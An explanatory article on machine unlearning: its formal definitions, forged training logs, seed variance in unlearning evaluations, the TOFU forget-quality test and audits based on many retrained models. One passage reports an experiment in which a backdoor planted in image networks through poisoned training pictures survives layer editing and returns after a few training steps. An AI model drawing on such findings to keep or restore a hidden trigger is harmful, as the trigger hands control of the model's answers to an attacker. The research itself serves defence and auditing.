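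Finally, the BERT studies counted changed answers, while the jailbreak study compared rates over 20 answers and corrected them for noise. A fine-tuning seed that changes many nearly tied answers would appear to have a large effect when counting changed answers, but a much smaller one when comparing noise-corrected rates. To separate these explanations, an experiment could fine-tune the 75 DataDecide models on an ordinary classification task with several seeds and apply both measurements.

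## What does "as if the data had never been used" mean when retraining has many outcomes?

The phrase can mean that an unlearned model has the same weights as a retrained model, that it gives the same outputs, or that unlearning produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining does. Only the third meaning still applies when training is random. However, it describes the unlearning procedure and leaves much about any one released model unspecified.

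### The same weights

The strictest standard requires exactly the weights the developer would have obtained without the forget set. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives this as the goal of exact deletion. This standard makes sense when the data fully determine the model. Suppose the "model" is the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. To delete the 9, the developer multiplies the average by three, subtracts 9 and divides by two. The result is 3, the same average the developer would have obtained from 2 and 4 alone.

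*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to an image classifier. The classifier has 544 hand-designed filters, and exact formulas determine its remaining weights. The data enter the main formula only through sums, so the researchers could subtract the deleted pictures' contributions and recheck the few later choices that might change. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result always matched full retraining up to rounding error. The trade-off was lower accuracy, which was only 49 per cent on CIFAR-10.

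An ordinary neural network has no single set of retrained weights to match. Requiring only similar weights doesn't help much, because two retrained networks can have very different weights.

Unlearning can also fail even when the resulting weights are close to those from retraining. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which every training example affects only its own weight. All weights start at zero, so a nonzero weight shows that its example was in the training data. An unlearning method might shrink such a weight from 5 to 0.01. The model would then be very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looked at the weight would know that the example had been used.

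### The same outputs

Most people only see a model's outputs, so an auditor might compare those instead. The auditor still has to choose a retrained model to compare against, and this choice can matter a lot. Two of Summers and Dinneen's image networks typically gave different answers on more than a tenth of the test pictures. It is more reasonable to require that the unlearned model's outputs fall within the range found among retrained models.

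But Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based on outputs can show that a model has forgotten something. They take any model that gives the desired outputs, such as a retrained one, and add to its hidden layer all the internal features of the original model, connected to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every input, but the model now contains everything the original's features encoded. Similarly, if a developer makes a classifier "forget" a category by deleting its output unit, the classifier never predicts that category again, but its hidden layers haven't changed.

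The researchers also tested this on networks with a backdoor, a hidden pattern in some training pictures that teaches the network to give an attacker's chosen answer whenever it appears. Editing one layer reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 per cent, but earlier layers still stored the pattern. One to ten further training steps restored the backdoor. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned pictures was enough, while the same step had almost no effect on a network that had never had the backdoor.

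How much this matters depends on who can change the model. Someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot cannot use features that don't affect its output. If the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, other people may be able to restore what it seemed to have lost.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compare hidden layers as well. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell forgotten data from other data using a layer's values. A network never trained on a category may still separate it from the others by its appearance, so a probe that does better than guessing doesn't prove that unlearning failed. To account for this, they train several networks without the forget set, using different seeds, and check whether the unlearned network's probe score falls within their range. This comparison can reveal a hidden trace, but it cannot rule one out,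 since the probe may miss it.

### The same distribution of models

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, proposed a definition that allows for random training. Let A be the training algorithm, including its random choices, D the dataset and D₋ᵢ the dataset without record i. A deletion operation R is exact if, for every dataset and every record,

R(D, A(D), i) =_d A(D₋ᵢ)

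The symbol =_d means "equal in distribution". For any given set of models, deletion must be as likely as retraining to produce a model in that set. This standard is called exact unlearning. Retraining from scratch meets it whichever seed the developer uses, so two retrained models can differ without either being wrong.

Exact unlearning takes a lot of computation for neural networks. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, the only known way to achieve it in these models is to retrain the whole model or the parts trained on the forget set.

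Exact deletion also doesn't guarantee privacy. Ginart and colleagues point out that even an algorithm that publishes its entire dataset could support exact deletion, because the next version would omit the deleted record. Anyone who kept the first version would still have that record. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an attacker both the old and the new model, the attacker could identify the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98, even though the deletion was exact.

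### How much difference ε and δ allow

Because exact unlearning costs so much, most formal work allows the two distributions to differ slightly. For a forget set S and an unlearning algorithm U, the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning that Triantafillou and colleagues use requires

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Here D∖S is the retain set, and R now stands for any set of possible models. Both inequalities must hold for every R. If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning.

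Guo and colleagues use the same inequalities for deleting one record, and call the guarantee (ε, δ)-certified removal, or ε-certified removal if δ is zero. They require the inequalities to hold for every dataset and every record. Triantafillou and colleagues fixed one dataset and one forget set for their competition, which gives a weaker guarantee because a method that works for ordinary records may fail for an unusual one.

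Suppose that R contains all models that answer a certain question correctly. Retraining without the forget set produces such a model with probability 0.10, and unlearning produces one with probability 0.15. With δ = 0, both this property and its opposite limit how small ε can be:

| Property of the model | Retraining | Unlearning | Larger divided by smaller | Smallest possible ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
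| Answers correctly | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.50 | ln 1.50 ≈ 0.41 |
| Does not answer correctly | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | ln 1.06 ≈ 0.06 |

So ε is at least 0.41. It may be larger, since another property could separate the two procedures more clearly.

One way to interpret ε is to imagine an observer who initially thinks a model is equally likely to have been unlearned or retrained. If the model answers the question correctly, the odds become 3 to 2, and the observer should be 60 per cent confident that it was unlearned. With δ = 0, the confidence can never exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever the observer tests. This limit is useful when ε is 0.41, but an ε of 5 allows more than 99 per cent confidence. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) often estimates an ε above 50, which gives practically no protection, for several common unlearning methods that come without a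 proof.

The δ term allows for rare failures. With δ = 0.05, the example would be compatible with ε = 0, because 0.15 is no more than 0.10 + 0.05. But the same δ would also allow a procedure that retrains properly 19 times out of 20 and otherwise returns the original model, so δ has to be very small if each deletion matters.

### Why certified methods add noise

In Guo and colleagues' linear model, randomness can make approximate deletion possible. If training is deterministic, a leftover weight of 0.01 always reveals the deleted example, because retraining always gives zero. No finite ε is enough with δ = 0. If the developer instead adds a random number b to the weight, with a probability density proportional to e^(−10|b|), the noise is typically about ten times as large as the leftover 0.01. Any observed weight is then at most e^0.1 times as likely under one procedure as under the other,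 so the deletion satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1.

The actual method is slightly different. It adds a random term to the loss during the original training. When someone asks for a deletion, the method takes one calculated step towards the weights that would be best without the record. This step leaves a small error, and the random term hides the information in that error.

Ordinary variation between seeds can't simply replace this noise. The proof requires knowing the noise's distribution and a limit on the error it has to mask, and nobody knows either for a large neural network. Most certified methods also require a convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks don't have. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of recent methods with guarantees for non-convex losses.

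### The choice of reference algorithm

Ginart et al. and Guo et al. define the reference as the developer's own training algorithm, run on the retain set. Other definitions use a different reference, so the same ε can mean different things.

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, compare two runs of the unlearning algorithm. In one, the developer trains on all the data and then unlearns S. In the other, the developer trains on the retain set and then runs the unlearning algorithm with an empty request. In the notation used above, the two results are

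U(S, A(D), T(D)) and U(∅, A(D∖S), T(D∖S))

where T stands for summary statistics that the developer keeps instead of the full dataset. The two results must satisfy the (ε, δ) inequalities for every forget set up to a certain size. If unlearning adds noise, the reference then contains the same noise, and the developer doesn't have to add any to the original model.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues give a still broader definition. It requires only that some reference algorithm, using the retain set alone, gives nearly the same distribution as unlearning. The choice of reference can change the result a lot. In the example above, suppose the developer names a reference that trains on the retain set and then adds noise, and that it produces a correct answer with probability 0.14. The smallest ε compatible with this property falls from 0.41 to ln(0.15/0.14), or about 0.07, although the unlearned models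 are the same.

In an extreme case, the unlearning algorithm throws the model away and returns an untrained network. If the reference algorithm also returns an untrained network, the two match perfectly and ε is zero. This correctly counts as unlearning, because the untrained network contains nothing from the forget set. But it's nothing like the model the developer would have trained without that data. An auditor who sees a certificate should therefore ask which reference it uses and whether anyone would have trained a model that way.

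The reference algorithm must also be fixed before anyone knows the dataset and the deletion request. Otherwise the developer could build the deleted records into it, and any unlearning method could pass.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also give a version of the guarantee for an observer who knows the starting weights and the order of the data. It must hold for every combination of the two, and the reference algorithm may depend on them. Variation in starting weights and data order can no longer hide a trace of the forget set, so the protection has to come from other randomness, such as added noise.

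### The same weights from different data

Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer can rewrite a training log so that the same model appears to come from data without the deleted record. They call this forging. An inspector checks such a log by repeating individual training steps, but has to accept small differences because hardware doesn't always reproduce a result exactly. The steps in a forged log therefore don't have to match exactly either.

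They tried this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. For each step that used the deleted record, they drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one that led to weights closest to the original step's. With batches of 1,000 examples, the error was about 10⁻⁶. Large batches make forging easier because their averages are more alike.

Training with a record may produce the same weights as training without it, which is a serious problem for any definition of unlearning based on weights. If unlearning only means reaching weights that training without the record could have produced, the developer can leave the model unchanged and claim to have finished. For the same reason, similarity to a retrained model can't prove that the record was absent from training.

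The distributional definition avoids this problem because it depends on how probable a model is under the reference algorithm, whereas a forged log shows only that the algorithm could have produced the model. If the developer does nothing to remove a record, the distribution of models is still the one produced by training on all the data. That distribution differs from the one produced by retraining without the record whenever the record had a noticeable effect.

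Sometimes a model meets this standard without being changed. Guo and colleagues mention differential privacy, a way of training that strictly limits how much any single record can change the probability of any result. Training is then nearly as likely to produce a given model with the record as without it, so there is little to remove. But such training usually makes models considerably less accurate.

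Thudi and colleagues extend their objection to distributions. A developer could choose the batches so that training without the record gives the same distribution of models as training with it. But the developer would have to design that choice to imitate the record's effect, and fixing the reference algorithm in advance rules this out. The distributional definition therefore still works, but only as a claim about the procedure. Thudi and colleagues also think unlearning has to be defined in terms of the procedure.

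An auditor still has to find out which procedure the developer ran, and neither the final weights nor an ordinary log can prove it. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which would let outsiders confirm which data went into a calculation. They acknowledge that this isn't enough, because a developer could work out the forged batches beforehand and then run verified training on them. Auditors would also need some control over where the batches came from.

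### What this means for one released model

Suppose that every model trained on a record answers a question about it correctly, while 10 per cent of models retrained without it do so by chance. An unlearning method makes the model answer wrongly in 90 per cent of cases and leaves it unchanged in the other 10 per cent. Ten per cent of the unlearned models then answer correctly, the same share as with retraining, so ε could be zero on this property. But the method removed nothing from the models that still answer correctly.

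This method would not meet the full definition, because the untouched models would differ from retrained ones in other ways, such as the confidence of their predictions. But an auditor can't test every property, or tell from one released model how often the method fails.

Even if unlearning is exact, 10 per cent of the released models will answer correctly. If the answer is someone's home address, knowing that retraining would have carried the same risk won't reassure them. A low ε means that the procedure adds little to this risk, but the person can learn more about whether the released model gives their address by querying it.

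### When a retrained model is still unsafe

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) objects that people often want something from unlearning that retraining doesn't provide. It distinguishes between removing data from a model's training and suppressing unwanted content in its outputs. Retraining, which researchers often call the "gold standard" for unlearning, does the first but doesn't guarantee the second.

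One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they include personal photographs that show the character, for example from Disney World. The model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse when someone enters the name.

The same can happen with dangerous knowledge. A model that has learned school chemistry may be able to work out the formula of a toxic molecule that appears nowhere in its training data. Removing all school chemistry from the data would be excessive, and it might still not be enough, because users can supply missing information in their prompts.

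It's also often unclear what the forget set should contain. A developer who wants a model to forget Spiderman, for example, has to decide whether to remove photographs of children in Spiderman costumes too. Each choice gives a different retain set and therefore a different reference distribution. More training runs can show how much retrained models vary for one retain set, but not which retain set is right.

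In discussing copyright cases, Bogen and colleagues see a flaw in the argument that a model copied an artist's work because a version trained without it gives different outputs. Training is nondeterministic, so two models trained on exactly the same data may also give different outputs. Similar outputs wouldn't show that the original model didn't copy the work either, since the remaining data may contain other copies or imitations of it.

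Retraining can still be the right reference for some purposes. Bogen and colleagues accept that removing a person's data may be enough when the person objects that a company used it without consent, even if the model can still infer things about them from other sources. But if the aim is to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, the auditor should test for those instructions directly, because a model that perfectly matches retrained models could still give them.

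In the backdoor experiment, for example, the researchers assumed that the developer had found only 10 per cent of the poisoned pictures. After retraining without those pictures, the attack still succeeded 76 to 100 per cent of the time, because the other poisoned pictures remained in the data. Editing one layer weakened the attack much more, at least until further training. An auditor who measured success by similarity to the retrained networks would have given the edit a lower score for weakening the attack.

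## How reliable is an unlearning test that starts from one trained model?

A test that starts from one trained model can reveal a lot about that model, but it is often poor evidence about the unlearning method. The same method can work well on one model and badly on another that differs only in its training seed. Researchers often repeat the unlearning several times to allow for chance, but this helps little if they start from the same trained model each time.

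### Two seeds in one experiment

An unlearning experiment has two sources of randomness. The training seed affects which model the developer starts with, and the unlearning seed affects what the unlearning procedure does to that model, for example by changing the order in which it uses the data. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) cites published evaluations that used three, five or ten unlearning seeds but only one training seed. For deterministic unlearning methods, researchers often report a single run.

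Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image networks with 75 training seeds and applied each unlearning method to every trained network with ten unlearning seeds. The images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and CIFAR-20, which groups the same classes into 20 broader ones. In some tests the network had to forget a whole class, and in others only one of the narrow classes inside a broad one. The researchers repeated each kind of test with five different classes.

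Their main measure was forget accuracy, the share of test pictures from the forgotten class that the network still classifies correctly. They split its variance into a part due to the training seed and a part due to the unlearning seed. The table gives these variances in squared percentage points, averaged over the forgotten classes.

| Method | Whole class: training seed | Whole class: unlearning seed | Narrow class: training seed | Narrow class: unlearning seed |
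|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (corrected) | 455.2 | 0 | 295.1 | 0 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 43.4 |

SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. UNSIR briefly trains the network on artificial noise in place of the forgotten class, then repairs the network by training it on some of the retained pictures. Bad Teacher trains the network to match the outputs of an untrained network on the forget set, and Random Labels trains it on wrong labels for those pictures.

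The very large figure for SSD corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, but some of this instability may come from unsuitable settings. Lanyon and colleagues found an error in the method's published code, which averaged numbers over a batch before squaring them instead of afterwards. This made the result depend on how the data were shuffled, although the method was supposed to be deterministic. They corrected the error but did not retune the method's settings. With the original code, the training-seed variance on whole classes was only 0.1.

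### Why more unlearning runs don't help

Suppose a researcher trains I models and runs the unlearning J times on each. The score of unlearning run j on model i is

Z_ij = μ + a_i + b_ij

where μ is the method's average score over all possible runs, a_i is the deviation due to the training run and b_ij is the deviation due to the unlearning run. Their variances are σ²_train and σ²_unlearn.

Averaging the J scores from one model reduces the variance of the b terms to σ²_unlearn / J. It does nothing to a_i, which is the same in all J scores. The average for one model therefore has a variance of σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J. Averaging over I independently trained models divides this by I:

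variance of the average score = (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

With UNSIR's variances for whole classes, the formula gives:

| Training seeds (I) | Unlearning seeds for each (J) | Standard deviation of the average (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 |

The second and fourth rows both use ten unlearning runs, but the fourth spreads them over ten trained models, which cuts the error by more than half. A researcher using the second row's design would also greatly underestimate the error. The ten scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, giving an estimated standard error of 4.8/√10, or 1.5 points, when the real figure is 6.4.

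For a fixed number of unlearning runs, using more training seeds makes the test more reliable, even if the unlearning seed causes most of the variance. When Random Labels is used to unlearn a narrow class, one training seed with ten unlearning seeds gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 2.2 points for ten training seeds with one unlearning seed each.

Training usually costs much more than unlearning, however, so it can be worth running the unlearning more than once on each model. Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of unlearning seeds per model, which in the notation used here is

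J = √( (σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) · (c_train / c_unlearn) )

rounded up, where c_train is the cost of training a model and c_unlearn the cost of unlearning and testing it once. If training costs ten times as much, UNSIR's variances give J = 3.

High precision can still be impractical. Estimating UNSIR's forget accuracy for a whole class to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 184 training runs on average, though the number varies enormously between forgotten classes. Telling a good method from a useless one does not require such precision. But if two methods differ by 3 points after ten training runs each, a researcher should not be confident about which is better.

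All this applies only to claims about the method. A developer can measure the forget accuracy of one finished model directly.

### The retrained models varied less

Lanyon and colleagues also retrained networks without the forgotten pictures. These networks typically varied less than many of the unlearned ones, both in forget accuracy and in accuracy on the retained classes. An auditor who has only one network of each kind may therefore be more likely to be misled by an untypical unlearned network than by an untypical retrained one.

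This result does not show that a single reference is reliable in general. Retrained networks are never trained to predict a class that was removed entirely, so nearly all of them will score close to zero on it. Accuracy is also an average over many pictures, so stable accuracy does not mean that the loss on a single deleted record is stable.

Lanyon and colleagues also tested a model that ranks search results, to see whether the problem extends beyond image recognition. Ten clients trained the model together from simulated clicks, and unlearning had to remove the influence of malicious clients. Ranking quality varied much more across ten trained models, each with one unlearning run, than across ten unlearning runs on one trained model. This held for all three simulated patterns of user behaviour.

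### Ten seeds for eighteen methods

Before that study, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, compared 18 unlearning methods using ten training seeds. They tested the methods on nine combinations of five image datasets and two network designs. For each combination, they trained ten original networks and ten retrained ones from the same ten seeds. They then unlearned a random tenth of the training data.

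They tried 300 configurations when choosing each method's settings, because poor tuning alone can make a method look bad. They scored an unlearned network by how far its accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets differed from a retrained network's, and also tested whether an attacker could recognise the forgotten data. They averaged the results over the ten seeds. If a method did not produce ten usable networks, they counted it as a failure on that combination.

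That last rule can reveal occasional failures that an average hides. Suppose a method ruins one model in ten. A test with one training seed has a 90 per cent chance of missing this, while a test with ten seeds has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰). A developer who plans to use the method on hundreds of models would want more than ten seeds.

In the wider comparison, the winner of the 2023 unlearning competition was less reliable across other datasets and network designs, while the second-place method was consistently among the best. Because the experiments varied the dataset and network design as well as the seed, this change in order doesn't show how much the seed alone can affect a ranking.

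### The "forget quality" test

A widely used test for language models compares an unlearned model with just one retrained model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *TOFU*, a benchmark built around 200 fictitious authors. They had GPT-4 invent the authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned a language model on all 4,000 pairs, and the unlearning method then had to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). The reference, called the retain model, is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the pairs about the remaining authors.

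For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark calculates a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for the length of the answers. There are five wrong answers. The correct answer is a paraphrase because a model may give an inflated probability to the exact wording in its training data. One question is about the genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. A model that knows the author should have a low truth ratio.

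The benchmark then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retain model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value x, this test takes the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most x in each model, and finds the largest gap D between the two shares. From the formulas that Maini and colleagues give, the p-value for n questions per model works out as

p = 2 · e^(−nD²)

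with a maximum of 1. This p-value is the "forget quality". A low value means that the two sets of truth ratios are clearly different, and Maini and colleagues read a high value as a sign of strong forgetting.

Forget quality depends only on the gap and the number of questions. If the gap is 0.15, for example, the forget quality is about 0.8 with 40 questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.0002 with 400. The test treats the questions as a random sample and checks whether the gap could be due to the choice of questions. It treats both models as fixed, so it doesn't account for how much the truth ratios would change if someone trained the retain model again.

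With enough questions, the test would find a significant difference between two retain models trained from different seeds, even if their truth ratios differed only slightly. But it may miss a real trace of the deleted authors if there are few questions. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, which on 40 questions is weak evidence of unlearning.

The test also doesn't account for which question each truth ratio came from. If one model has ratios of 0.5 and 2 on two questions and the other has 2 and 0.5, their distributions are identical and D is zero. An unlearned model could therefore pass even if it still answers questions about one author well, as long as it does unusually badly on questions about another.

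Maini and colleagues decided against comparing probabilities directly, partly because a retain model trained twice with different seeds could give different probabilities. To check their own measure, they compared three retain models, trained without 10, 5 and 1 per cent of the data respectively. On questions that none of the compared models had trained on, the p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. This is reassuring, but the check involved only three models, and two of the three comparisons used just 40 questions.

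They also considered the unlearning competition's approach of training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, but judged it infeasible for language models. Pretraining that many models is infeasible, but the benchmark requires repeating only the fine-tuning. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on the fictitious authors in about ten minutes. At that rate, 500 runs in sequence would take about three and a half days. The resulting references would all share one pretrained model, so they would not cover variation from pretraining.

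Using five training seeds, Lanyon and colleagues found that some unlearning methods varied widely in both forget quality and general usefulness. For gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set step by step, individual models spanned nearly the full range of both scores. The spread in usefulness is the clearer warning against relying on one model, because forget quality is a p-value, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when two samples come from the same distribution. Forget quality can therefore vary widely even among models that have all forgotten equally well.

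### What current versions do

The benchmark's successor still uses one retain model for each forget set. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that now maintains the benchmark. The software still measures forget quality with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against a retain model. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists 16 fine-tuned models. Each of the four base models has one version trained on all the authors and one retain model for each of the three forget sets.

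Newer papers, including *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) and *TULIP* (September 2026), also define forget quality as a comparison with a single retrained model. The result depends heavily on whether the test uses the paraphrased answers or the original ones, a further weakness noted by *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025).

Dorna and colleagues have replaced forget quality with a combination of scores for memorisation, privacy and usefulness when ranking unlearning methods. The privacy score measures how closely an unlearned model resembles the retain model when someone tries to tell which data it was trained on, so it also depends on a single reference. GradDiff ranked last of eight methods with the privacy score included and first without it, because it pushed the model far past the retain model.

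They also tested the measures on 60 models that differed in training data, learning rate and length of training. Half of the models had learned the facts about the forgotten authors. A version of the truth ratio separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.95, so the truth ratio can be informative across quite different training runs. But it is easier to tell full knowledge from none than to detect a faint trace, and these models varied by design, not only by seed.

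### The order of training matters too

A test on one trained model also covers only one training history. Developers fine-tune language models in several stages and can order those stages differently. Changing the order changes the training recipe, while changing the seed does not, but someone who unlearns data from a finished model may not know which order its developer used.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study whether this matters for "local" unlearning methods, which use only gradients from the forget set. A gradient shows how to change the weights to raise or lower the loss. Their standard of success, retrain equivalence, requires an unlearned model's predictions to be close to those of a model retrained without the forget set.

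The first proof covers linear models with more weights than the data can determine. One model trains on dataset A and then B, while another trains on B and then A. In each stage, a penalty keeps the weights near those from the previous stage, so the two models end up with different weights. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one weight, w, which is also its prediction for the forgotten example, and that the loss is (w − y)², where y is the correct answer. A gradient ascent step of size η changes w to w + 2η(w − y), which multiplies the error w − y by 1 + 2η. If η is 0.05, each step makes the error 10 per cent larger. The gap between two models' predictions grows at the same rate, so predictions that start 0.1 apart are 0.26 apart after ten steps and 11.7 apart after 50.

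The general theorem says that, after a certain number of steps, the average squared difference d between the two models' predictions on m test points satisfies

d ≥ (σ² · ‖PΔ‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where t is the number of steps and Δ is the difference between the weights before unlearning. P picks out the part of that difference that affects predictions on the forget set, σ reflects how strongly this part affects the test predictions, and ρ is the growth rate per step. All of these quantities are positive, so the difference grows exponentially. Once d exceeds four times the permitted distance from the retrained model, at most one of the two models can be close enough to it.

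The theorem alone supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. It guarantees a violation only after enough steps of gradient ascent, and developers stop early because gradient ascent eventually ruins the model. It also compares both models with a single retrained model, whereas an auditor might reasonably want a separate reference for each training order.

Yu and colleagues addressed both points in experiments with five pretrained Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, the fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in this order but placed the refusals first, second, third or last, which produced four versions of each model. They then made every version unlearn the refusals. Retraining without the refusals would involve the same three stages in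 the same order for all four versions, so they share one reference recipe.

The models diverged within a few unlearning steps. The loss of accuracy on mathematics problems differed by over 20 per cent between training orders. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, for example, gradient ascent changed accuracy by between −0.225 and +0.059, depending on when the model had learned the refusals. In two of the Llama models, even versions that gave nearly identical predictions beforehand diverged during unlearning, so testing a model before unlearning may not show how it will respond.

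Each ordering had only one fine-tuned model per base model, so some of these differences may come from ordinary variation between runs. That variation is unlikely to explain why, with gradient ascent, all five base models were slowest to forget the refusals when they had learned them last. If the order made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 1,000.

Training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a refusal and two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, then made it unlearn one of the two wordings. In four of six training orders, only that wording became less likely, while in the other two, both wordings did. An auditor who checked only the unlearned wording would have passed all six models.

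These results concern local methods, which use only gradients from the forget set. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also use retained data, prepare for unlearning during training or come with a formal guarantee. They conclude that a local method cannot guarantee retrain equivalence without taking the model's training history into account. Using retained data takes a method outside the theorem but doesn't necessarily make its results stable. UNSIR trains on retained images, and its results still varied widely with the training seed.

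## How can an unlearning audit use many retrained models?

An auditor can retrain many models without the forget set, apply the unlearning method to many others, and measure how well an observer can tell the two groups apart. This follows the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares two distributions of models. If even a good observer does little better than guessing, the unlearning has probably worked, at least for the outputs that the observer examined. The main obstacle is the computation needed to train enough models, because a simple comparison of N models with N others cannot measure an ε much larger than ln N.

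### Guessing which models were retrained

The 2023 unlearning competition used this approach. Its model was a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups, and the forget set contained about 2 per cent of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the full evaluation, which works as follows:

1. Train N original models on all the data, each with a different seed.
2. Train N more models on the retain set only.
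3. Apply the unlearning method to each of the original models.
4. Take one forgotten photograph and record the probability p that each unlearned and each retrained model gives to the correct age group. Convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), called the logit.
5. Look for a rule that separates the two groups of logits, and calculate ε from its error rates.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every forgotten photograph.

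The logit spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9.

The simplest rule sets a threshold and counts every model whose logit is above it as unlearned. Some unlearning methods produce logits that cluster in the middle of the retrained models' range, where no single threshold works well, so the organisers also tried pairs of thresholds and assigned every model between them to the more concentrated group. They kept whichever rule gave the largest ε, because a weak rule's failure to tell the two groups apart is poor evidence of unlearning.

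A rule can make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that it takes for retrained ones, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. The estimate is

ε̂ = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

Suppose that there are 20 models of each kind. A rule misjudges one unlearned model (FPR = 0.05) and four retrained ones (FNR = 0.20). With δ = 0, the two terms are

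ln(0.95/0.20) = ln 4.75 ≈ 1.6

ln(0.80/0.05) = ln 16 ≈ 2.8

so ε̂ is about 2.8. The rule gives the verdict "retrained" for 80 per cent of the retrained models but only 5 per cent of the unlearned ones, which is 16 times as often. The definition allows a ratio of at most e^ε, so if these are the true rates, ε must be at least ln 16.

To rank the methods, the organisers gave each photograph points that halved with every additional 0.5 of ε, and averaged the points over the forget set. They then multiplied this forgetting score by the unlearned models' accuracy relative to the retrained models, on both the retain set and the test set. The method with the best forgetting score, which reset 99 per cent of the weights in most layers before retraining on the retain set, lost more from this accuracy adjustment than any other method.

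Many papers measure the difference in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained model, which takes much less compute. In the competition analysis, methods with similar accuracy differences had very different forgetting scores.

### Do cheaper versions give the same ranking?

In their later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues used N = 1,024 and repeated the whole evaluation 20 times to obtain confidence intervals. They compared this with three ways of saving computation:

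| Version | Original models trained | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Full: new models for every repeat | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Random draws from a pool, with repeats allowed | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Same models in every repeat, with new unlearning runs | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original model, unlearned again and again | 1 | 1,024 |

The first three versions gave similar scores and ranked the methods the same way. The last version underrated a method called Fanchuan, which adds no random noise. If such a method always starts from the same model, its results may be too alike to cover the range of retrained models, even if it unlearns well. The competition had used this last version, with N = 512, because it needed the least compute. The result fits Lanyon and colleagues' finding that repeating the unlearning is no substitute for repeating the training.

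An auditor could therefore reasonably reuse one set of about 1,000 models of each kind, but the resulting confidence interval would be too narrow because it leaves out the randomness in training those particular models. The organisers also compared the versions on only one dataset and one network design.

Even the third version takes far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat the purpose if every deletion needed such an audit. Auditing a method once and then using it for many requests could make sense, but only if the results carry over to new data. When the competition organisers tried the methods on handwritten characters with little further tuning, some of the best entries no longer beat older methods.

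### The largest ε that N models can show

With N models on each side, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/N, so the estimate of ε can't go much higher than ln N, which is 6.2 for 512 models and 6.9 for 1,024. The highest estimates in the competition analysis were about 6, and some photographs came close to this with all twelve methods tested. Because those estimates are near the limit, the true ε for these photographs might be about 6 or much higher, even 60.

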